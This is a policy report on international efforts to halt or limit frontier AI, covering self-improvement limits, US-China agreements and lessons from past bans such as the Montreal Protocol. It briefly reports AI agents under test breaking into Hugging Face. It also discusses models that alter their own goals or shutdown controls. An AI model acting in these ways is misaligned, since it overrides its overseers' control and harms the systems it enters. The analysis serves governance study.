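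Many resilience measures, such as screening DNA orders, are worth having whichever side is right. Scher and colleagues agree that such defences are valuable but doubt they are enough, because some technologies favour the attacker and defences may arrive too late. The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI's effects will come. Governments will have time to adapt if those effects spread at the pace of human institutions, but not if a model could do irreversible harm soon after its creation.

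### Narrower designs

Several proposals would restrict less than the draft does.

| Design | What it would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The draft agreement | New training above 10²⁴ operations and research on stronger general AI | Existing models and specialised systems |
| A limit on self-improvement | AI that improves itself or its successors without human control | Larger models that people develop |
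| A verified slowdown | Secret, rapid development | Slower development in the open |
| A prepared pause | Nothing until an agreed trigger | Everything until then |

The limit on self-improvement has recently attracted the most attention. Ginns and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as an AI system proposing, making, testing and adopting changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. The worry is that each improved system would produce the next one faster, leaving people no time to notice a problem. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit the practice until it is safe and to set a common threshold that independent bodies can verify. It notes that companies currently set and judge their own limits. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) calls for investment in hardware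 verification at the same time, so that a later agreement could include both the United States and China.

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for an American law of this kind. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or that change their own goals or shutdown controls. The ban would end once federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges.

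The public would give up much less under a limit on self-improvement than under the draft, because companies could keep releasing better models. The limit would also apply to a handful of companies, so nobody would have to search for 16-chip clusters. But it is harder to define what the limit prohibits. AI already does much of the work at Anthropic, and a company could comply on paper by having an employee approve each change without examining it properly. Human approval of an autonomous weapon's targets has the same weakness. A violation would also look like ordinary software development, so satellites and power meters would help little, and regulators would depend on auditors with access to the company's records. The limit also would not prevent people from building a superintelligence through larger training runs that they directed themselves.

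A slowdown would not require defining one forbidden activity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his co-authors recommend that companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). He wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the internal numbers that would let someone else run the model. Outsiders could then check a company's work without being able to copy its product. This openness would also help rivals catch up, a serious drawback for whichever country is ahead.

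Some AI companies prefer to prepare for a pause without starting one. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors. Dawn quotes the company as saying that a meaningful pause would need agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs", along with rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing down if necessary (Fortune (2026)). Companies give up little by preparing now, but they would have to recognise the trigger in time and then stop just when their models were becoming most valuable. A Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Anthropic understated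 the barriers to controlling self-improving AI.

Others would keep the full halt but make it short, and use AI systems to speed up safety research. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They doubt that early systems could solve the safety problem quickly, and a system strong enough to solve it might already be too dangerous to trust. The halt in their own draft has no end date. It would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked, though Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open.

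### The missing political will

The draft concedes that the political will for its proposed agreement does not exist, and the version published in July 2026 repeats the concession. The draft described the American and Chinese governments as not worried enough about superintelligence to halt development, but expected this to change if leaders came to understand the danger.

In the meantime, they suggest working toward the full agreement in stages. The two governments could set up hotlines, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs. They could also test inspection methods together before either accepted a limit. Unlike the Baruch Plan, this approach would not require either government to take a large, irreversible step first. But building trust this way could take years, during which chipmakers would produce more chips that inspectors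 would later have to find.

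## Which governments would have to join an AI ban and what they have agreed

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* depends on both the United States and China, because either could undo a halt by continuing AI development alone. Other proposals rely on the United States and its allies, or on middle powers such as Canada, France and South Korea, which have money and technology but can't match the United States or China. These coalitions control different things, so they could enforce different kinds of ban.

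| Coalition | What it controls | What it could enforce | How long a halt might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | The leading models and about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers | Limits on their own companies and strong pressure on others | A couple of years, or longer if they can also stop outsiders |
| United States and its allies | The best models and nearly every step in making advanced chips | Limits on their own companies and a chip embargo on others | Several months to a little over a year |
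| Middle powers alone | Essential chipmaking machines, factories and memory | A cut in the supply of new chips | No halt, only slower growth |

The first duration is the draft's estimate. The other two are rough inferences from China's lag behind the United States and from where companies make chips.

### If the United States stopped alone

The draft estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities roughly supports this. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this is a reasonable guide to China's position.

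Gan's formula from the first section implies that a follower takes about twice as long as its lag to catch up if four-fifths of its progress comes from borrowing. The table applies the formula to these two figures and to the two lags reported in the section on export controls.

| Measure | Lag | Catch-up time with no borrowing | Catch-up time with four-fifths borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
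| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 12–14 months |
| Chinese models, average for 2023–2025 | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |

Six months is still a reasonable estimate, though anything from three to 14 months is plausible. American companies' unreleased models would lengthen the delay, and growth in Chinese computing power during the halt would shorten it.

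Test scores also show a narrow gap, but score differences are hard to convert into months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a Stanford University report that put the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, published those results and may have chosen tests that suited its model.

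The six months cover only the time until the frontier starts to move again. A Chinese company that had caught up by then would still have to develop superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### If China stopped too

According to the draft, if both countries halted without global enforcement, the next competitor would catch up in "a couple of years." That looks optimistic unless the coalition also controls who can buy chips. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored about the same as the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral's score is uncertain, but the comparison suggests a gap of well under two years.

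An outsider wouldn't even have to start from its own models. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further.

A country outside the ban would mainly lack computing power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. If the country could buy enough chips, it might therefore be training near the frontier within about a year, but otherwise it might need far longer than two years.

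The United States and China can't enforce an AI ban by themselves, because they also need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to control the supply of chips. In Finke's example, China and the NATO countries sign, which would bring in the Netherlands but leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. For the ban to last, those three governments would have to join or at least enforce export controls against countries that stayed out.

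Other states might well join. MIRI, the institute that published the draft, expects the two leaders to attract nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by sanctioning those that are reluctant. American and Soviet pressure similarly helped to spread the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI argues that even if some states did not join, a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere.

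*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book that inspired the draft, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more confident. It argues that no government would race towards a technology it understood to be suicidal, and that a leader who disagreed about the danger would not defy several great powers prepared to use force. But it concedes that a reckless state might proceed if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The 10% chance of extinction that the draft cites is much closer to those odds than to certain death, so a government that accepted that estimate might still be tempted to build the technology.

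Members could also leave. Finke assumes that they have no way to switch off one another's chips, so they would stay mainly out of concern for their reputation. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, about the time an outsider would need to build a frontier data centre, so that members could resume development before the outsider overtook them. That would make an agreement easier to join than the draft, which has a 12-month notice period, but it would give the remaining members much less time to respond to a departure.

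### The United States and its allies

An allied coalition would control almost all advanced chip supply and could deny China new chips, rented computing power and spare parts for its chipmaking machines. But China would keep the chips it already has, along with Huawei's production. If the allies stopped their own development, their halt would last about as long as one by the United States alone, or somewhat longer if tighter controls slowed China down.

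Many supporters of an allied coalition want it to keep developing AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race, describes their plan as an American-led effort, like the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Democracies would develop superintelligence first and use the advantage to protect themselves from authoritarian states, which would be non-proliferation rather than a halt.

Using chip controls to hold China back also conflicts with a wider ban. The more the allies rely on these controls, the more a later request to stop would look to Chinese leaders like an attempt to make the American lead permanent. The allies could offer to relax the controls in exchange for a verified halt, but the extra chips would help China if the agreement collapsed.

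### Middle powers without either

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) acknowledges that middle powers can't match the United States or China across the full range of AI technology. But both countries need things that middle powers make. The Netherlands and Japan could withhold chipmaking machines, South Korea memory, and Taiwan chips. Forethought, a research organisation, has considered a plan for such countries to threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead of the United States. The threat would be meant to get them access to American models, not to bring about a ban, and Forethought admits that the idea is far outside mainstream politics.

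Advocates of a ban have also drafted an agreement under which middle powers would use trade restrictions to press other countries, including the superpowers, to accept a verified halt. A critic replied that the United States could threaten or reward members one at a time, which would make leaving early attractive. The drafters suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but accepted that the plan would work only if governments were deeply convinced of the danger.

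The critic's point is persuasive because most of the countries with leverage over chips also depend on American protection. The United States used that dependence to stop the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes, and could use it again against an embargo on its AI companies. Even a successful embargo would only slow the growth of computing power, because existing data centres would keep running and could still train the next model.

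Some middle powers would also prefer to compete. At the UN in September 2026, President Macron of France proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop a leading open-source model, so that nobody would have to depend on a great power, according to the Korean news outlet iNews24 (2026). If such a project succeeded, a ban would have to include one more developer.

### What governments agreed in late 2026

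Governments issued several joint statements on AI between September and November 2026. The table separates requests and statements of principle from commitments to act and from prohibitions.

| Date | Step | Governments | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for testing and a possible international institution | 20 countries and the European Commission | Words |
| 25 September | Talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents | United States and China | Commitment |
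| 9 November | Paris declaration on testing and safety standards | Six countries at signing | Commitment |
| 19 November | Human involvement in military AI and undefined "guardrails" | United States and China | Words |
| Introduced by September | Bills to ban superintelligence | Legislators in the United States and Britain | Proposed prohibition |

Finland and Norway led the September call. The list of signatories that Finland's president published at the launch also includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands is the only signatory that controls a main step in making AI chips. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the list, though other leaders could still sign.

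The call comes closest to a limit in proposing an institution that would convene governments when models cross "capability thresholds". It doesn't set any thresholds or suggest what governments should do when they meet. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the call but wanted countries to require licences, halt AI self-improvement and exclude unsafe companies from their markets. The signatories wouldn't need American or Chinese consent to exclude companies, and with the EU included, their combined market would be large enough to matter to those companies.

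The day after the call, President Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he refused to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the Justice Department would watch AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed with him. On 23 September they asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

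### What the United States and China agreed

Trump objected to an international scheme but not to a deal with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 25 September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to alert each other to "SI incidents". As in the American chip rule, "super intelligence" here means AI in general.

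CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two governments have not explained which incidents they would report, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a case like that summer's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

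US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they would keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

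The understanding on military AI was more specific. Bessent called it one of the main achievements of the trip, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026).

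Those two phrases set different limits. A rule for any military decision would cover a drone that chooses which soldier to attack, but a rule for major actions might not. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

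### The Paris declaration and the bills

The Paris declaration has fewer members than the September call but commits them to more. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluators checking their compliance.

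OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration although the American government did not, so middle powers may be able to influence American developers without an agreement with the United States. But Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the initial signatories. The declaration also relies on national authorities to set the standards, so a company's promise means little in a country that hasn't set any.

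The bills that Perrigo reported in September would go furthest, because they would prohibit superintelligence by law. They are unlikely to pass in the United States, where the current Congress is about to end and a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. A British ban would cover the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, but its parent company could move the work abroad. An American ban would have a much larger effect, but it would be unilateral without a matching Chinese law.

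### Whether rivals can agree on limits

The argument that competition rules out an agreement is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument and then rejects it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and Country A's payoff comes first in each pair.

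| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Country A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each instead of 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this underrates the danger of racing and overrates the benefit of winning. A race leaves less time for safety work and could tempt a country that is losing to start a war. The winner also might not be able to dominate the loser. Suppose, for illustration, that the added danger from any race lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing too (0.5) than by holding back (−1.5).

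Under those payoffs, each country wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so verification matters more than punishment. But if leaders still believe the payoffs in the first table, an agreement also needs penalties large enough to make racing unattractive. Trump's comment in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins" suggests that his view is closer to the first table.

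*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes restraint without a treaty. Each power would threaten to sabotage, mainly through cyberattacks, any rival AI project that seemed likely to give its owner a monopoly on power. This would make racing riskier even for a country that had promised nothing. But a government would have to discover the project in time and be sure of its purpose, since a mistaken attack could start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

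Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit mostly expected small steps. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the US and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but "aggressive action together" is very difficult because they value AI for competition. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, also thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

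The record of 2026 fits that view. The two governments agreed to warn each other about accidents and to keep people involved in military decisions, and neither step requires them to give up a more capable model. A warning about a runaway AI system helps the country that receives it and may help the sender avoid blame for an attack it didn't intend, so each side can benefit even if it expects to keep competing.

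A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each country's safety would depend on the other's compliance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also raises the doubts about verification and better algorithms described in the previous section. It suggests governments may have more success steering AI towards forms that favour defenders over attackers, though it says more research is needed on whether this is possible. The United States and China could cooperate on some of that work, such as finding and fixing flaws in software both countries use, without first agreeing on how capable AI should become.

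## Which features went with bans that held

The United States and China have so far agreed on AI only where they give up little. Most bans that have held also required little sacrifice, but in the most successful one, governments gave up a group of chemicals that whole industries depended on in the 1980s and 1990s.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics factories. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American companies sold more than $500 million of CFCs a year, and the country had over $128 billion of equipment that relied on them. Industry insisted that no acceptable,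 affordable substitute existed.

At first, rich countries only had to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1998. Members then repeatedly tightened the limits, eventually requiring rich countries to stop almost completely by the end of 1995 and poorer ones by 2010. When members agree to speed up a phase-out, the change binds all of them after six months, without new ratifications.

The protocol penalized countries that stayed outside by restricting their trade with members. From 1990 members could not buy the main CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell to them either, unless the non-member was already following the rules. Members also stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing CFCs from non-members. The protocol raised the possibility of restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. South Korea,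 which exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, joined in 1992 even though it was on its way to making all the CFCs it needed. The threat to restrict such goods probably helped to persuade it, though the OECD lists several other reasons. Members dropped the idea in 1993 because it was often impossible to detect whether a factory had cleaned a circuit board with CFCs.

India and China made it clear that they would join only with adequate financial help, so in 1990 members agreed on a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million for India and China. Contributions had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply, and some used the time to increase consumption. China's use of the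 main CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, while the European Union's fell by 88%.

The Montreal Protocol would not have worked without substitutes for CFCs, according to Megumi Seki of the UN's Ozone Secretariat in Mongabay's *Ever evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021). In 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, announced that it could have alternatives on the market within five years, given the right incentives. Some turned out to be cheaper than CFCs. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. People wanted refrigerators and electronics, and didn't much care which chemicals were used.

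UNEP notes that in 2008 the protocol and its parent convention became the first environmental treaties that every country had ratified. The 198 parties have phased out 99% of the chemicals, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Xinhua reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992. But the protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that leaks from this use, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

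There was also a serious violation. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, but emissions should have fallen steadily after global production ended in 2010. Instead, they rose. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes a year, come from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) by NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks.

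| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Mid-2010s | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

By 2013, air samples showed that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling too slowly, but scientists announced the apparent violation only in 2018. They used wind data to trace much of the extra gas to two Chinese provinces, Shandong and Hebei. Emissions then dropped quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) suggests that action by China's industry and government may explain why the ozone layer avoided a substantial delay in its recovery. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the extra gas, because the monitoring stations don't cover the whole world. Coverage may get worse, since the World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the network was shrinking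 (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

### The bans side by side

The table compares this record with the bans in earlier sections. It leaves out autonomous weapons and superintelligence because governments have not yet prohibited either. The value entries are rough judgements of how much states gave up by accepting each ban.

| What the ban covers | Led by | Checks | Penalties | Value given up | Who joined | Compliance | Condition in December 2026 |
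|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Rich countries | Reports, air samples | Lost trade | High, then low | Every country | High, with one large breach | Strong |
| Biological weapons | Britain and the superpowers | None | Weak | Low for most | 189 states | Huge Soviet breach | In force, still without inspectors |
| Chemical weapons | The superpowers | Inspectors | Lost trade and votes, sanctions | Fairly low | 193 states | Declared stocks destroyed, some attacks | In force, under strain |
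| Nuclear tests above ground | The superpowers and Britain | Air samples, other sensors | Rivals could resume | Low | Most states, not France or China | High | Strong |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | The superpowers | Inspectors | Sanctions, lost protection, force | High for a few | Nearly all states | High, with grave exceptions | Under strain |
| Anti-personnel mines | Canada, Norway, Austria | Self-reporting | Stigma | Low, then higher | About 160 states, few great powers | High until the war in Ukraine | Five states have left |
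| Blinding lasers | Sweden | None | Stigma | Low | Over 100 states, including great powers | No known use in battle | Strong |
| Cloned babies | National governments | National | Often prison | Low | Many states, no treaty | No confirmed case | Holding |
| Gene-edited babies | National governments | National | Often prison | Low so far | 75 of 106 states surveyed | One known project | Holding, under pressure |
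| Mirror bacteria | Scientists | By funders | Lost US grants | Low | US funding rule only | Nobody has made one | Very new |
| Unscreened DNA sales | United States, suppliers | Test orders planned | Lost customers | Low | Most capacity, not all suppliers | Uneven | US rule starts fully in 2027 |
| Technology for the Soviet bloc | United States | National licensing | Often small | Moderate | 17 allies | Leaky | Ended in 1994 |
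| AI chips for China | United States | National licensing | Prosecution | High | A few partners | Much smuggling | In force, often revised |
| Certain AI uses in the EU | EU institutions | Regulators | Large fines | Low | 27 states | Mostly unknown | New |

### Four explanations

The theory that things are easy to ban when nobody wants them fits much of the table, but not all of it. Armies had no plans that depended on blinding lasers, hardly anyone needed a cloned baby, and the superpowers could test bombs underground instead of in the open air. But the theory doesn't fit CFCs, and it can't explain why South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear programmes that their leaders wanted. Other governments saw little value in biological weapons, but the Soviet government saw more and broke the ban on them.

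The theory can also become circular, because a ban can change the value of what it prohibits. CFCs would have looked indispensable in 1986 but barely necessary for rich countries ten years later, partly because the ban created a market for substitutes. Countries that had considered mines nearly useless came to value them after watching Russia invade Ukraine. Value at the time of signing is therefore a poor guide to whether a ban will last.

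A second possible explanation is that violations were easy to see. Fallout and CFCs spread through the air, where they could be detected, and inspectors could weigh chemical weapons and watch their destruction. But the ban on blinding lasers has held even though nobody checks for them. Detection also helps only if other governments are able and willing to respond. Inspectors caught North Korea early, and it still built a bomb.

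Agreement among the great powers went with success most clearly in the nuclear treaties, since Washington and Moscow could each restrain their own allies. They also sponsored the biological treaty, but the Soviet Union cheated on it on a vast scale. The mine ban worked for more than 20 years without the United States, Russia or China, but members began to leave once Russia threatened its neighbours. The cloning ban has not needed any agreement among the great powers.

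The costs of staying out explain much about who joined. They pushed South Korea towards joining the Montreal Protocol and American chemical companies towards supporting the chemical weapons treaty. Foreign companies have a similar reason to obey the EU's AI rules, because they want to sell in its market. But such costs did not sway North Korea, which accepted isolation, and the United States waived many of its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it wanted their help. The bans on blinding lasers and cloned babies did not rely on such costs.

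These explanations work better together than separately. Inspections, money and trade seem to have mattered least where a state had almost nothing to gain or, like North Korea, badly wanted a weapon. They mattered most in cases between these extremes, such as South Korea, which could be persuaded not to build a bomb, or an industry that could switch chemicals affordably.

### Evidence from hundreds of studies

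Fourteen well-known cases can't show how much each factor matters. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to measure this in a 2022 meta-analysis, which combines the results of many statistical studies. Over ten years they searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, Hoffman writes on the website of Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. An earlier protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had set out the comparisons by policy area and enforcement, so the team is less likely to have picked out these results afterwards.

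Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help outside trade and finance. They define enforcement as the power of a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

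Inspectors may help only where other governments will respond to a violation. By the first section's inequality, even perfect inspections don't deter a violator that loses nothing by being caught. This could explain why the result for oversight seems to count against inspectors.

The team also found signs that treaties worked better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because each additional government brings demands that weaken the text. Effects measured at signing were larger than those measured after the treaty became law, so publicity and contact between officials may do more than the legal obligation.

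The study has important limits. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team divided each estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-statistic. A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A treaty that reduces a harm by 20%, with a standard error of ten percentage points, gets the same score as one that reduces it by 2% with a standard error of one point.

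A finding of "no measurable effect" also doesn't rule out an effect. Poirier and Hoffman say that some treaties may lack rigorous studies, and a secret weapons programme is harder to measure than a trade flow. Governments may also put sanctions mainly into treaties they already intend to keep, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. And the average effect of environmental treaties is a poor guide to the effect of the Montreal Protocol, which has trade penalties that most of them lack.

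### Bans that governments never attempted

Governments tend to attempt bans that look achievable, so the historical success rate is a misleading guide to the chances of a hard ban. Suppose that easy bans succeed 80% of the time and hard ones 20%, and that governments attempt 40 easy bans and ten hard ones. They would succeed with 32 easy bans and two hard ones, or 68% overall, which is more than three times the success rate for hard bans.

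Selection can also make bans look less effective than they are. Governments may negotiate hardest over problems that are already growing, so a treaty can do some good even while the problem it addresses gets worse.

A useful comparison for AI would therefore be with technologies that powerful states wanted badly and could not replace. That leaves very few cases.

### Non-proliferation with norms of use

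Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, searched treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of a great power agreeing not to develop an important weapon unless it had something else that could do the same job. When the superpowers gave up biological weapons, they kept nuclear ones, and British analysts had already judged that biological weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a megaton bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit, where few planners wanted them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look feasible.

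They conclude that only one multilateral arrangement for powerful military technologies, which they call "NPT+", has a strong precedent. Under it, a few powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading, agree among themselves on how to use it, and compensate the countries that go without. The understandings between American and Chinese leaders on human control of nuclear and military AI decisions are early norms on use, but they don't include measures to stop the spread or compensate other countries.

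Such an arrangement is easier to reach than a ban that applies to everyone because it protects the position of the states whose consent matters most. It is also easier to monitor, since tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a great power does at home. Cheating matters less too, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

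The precedent is narrower than it sounds because it rests mainly on the nuclear treaty and groups of supplier countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues call one of those groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement, "very successful", but that is hard to reconcile with its weak rules and Russia's ability to block new controls. The test for substitutes is also loose, since a great power that gives up one weapon nearly always has another that does something similar.

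Non-proliferation may not be enough for AI. Once each superpower could survive a first strike and retaliate, another warhead gave it little advantage, so the superpowers could agree to limits. If each more capable AI system instead brings a new advantage, non-proliferation would reduce the number of countries taking risks, but those still allowed to develop AI would keep taking them.

The main objection to NPT+ is that it unfairly divides the world into "haves" and "have-nots", which was India's stated reason for rejecting the nuclear treaty. The division extends to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, as Wasil and colleagues note. Supporters can answer that weaker states benefit too, because each would otherwise have to arm against its neighbours. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest guaranteeing the excluded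 countries a share of AI's economic benefits, for instance by letting them use models over the internet without receiving copies. They concede that this would probably still leave some countries above others.

The objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still have a modern economy, but one that rents all its AI from abroad could lose a basic tool of business and government in a diplomatic dispute. France's proposal for a shared open-source model shows that even rich countries worry about this.

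### How AI and synthetic biology differ

AI is worth much more to the people who would have to give it up than most items in the table were. CFCs accounted for only about 2% of the value of the American goods and services that used them, and other chemicals could replace them. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable replacement, although specialised systems could do some of the same jobs. Controlling AI's inputs may also be expensive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that restricting access to chips may be impossible if ordinary business comes to need the same ones as dangerous AI. The value of synthetic biology varies more by application. Made-to-order DNA is valuable, but screening lets nearly all of the trade continue, while mirror bacteria have no market.

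Knowledge in both fields spreads more easily than uranium plants or chemical factories do. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used an AI system to search for toxic molecules. Within hours it listed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and many that it predicted to be more toxic. Inspectors could not have detected this. But someone would still need the right ingredients and skills to make the poisons, so governments have a better chance of controlling physical inputs than ideas. For AI, those inputs are the chips used in training.

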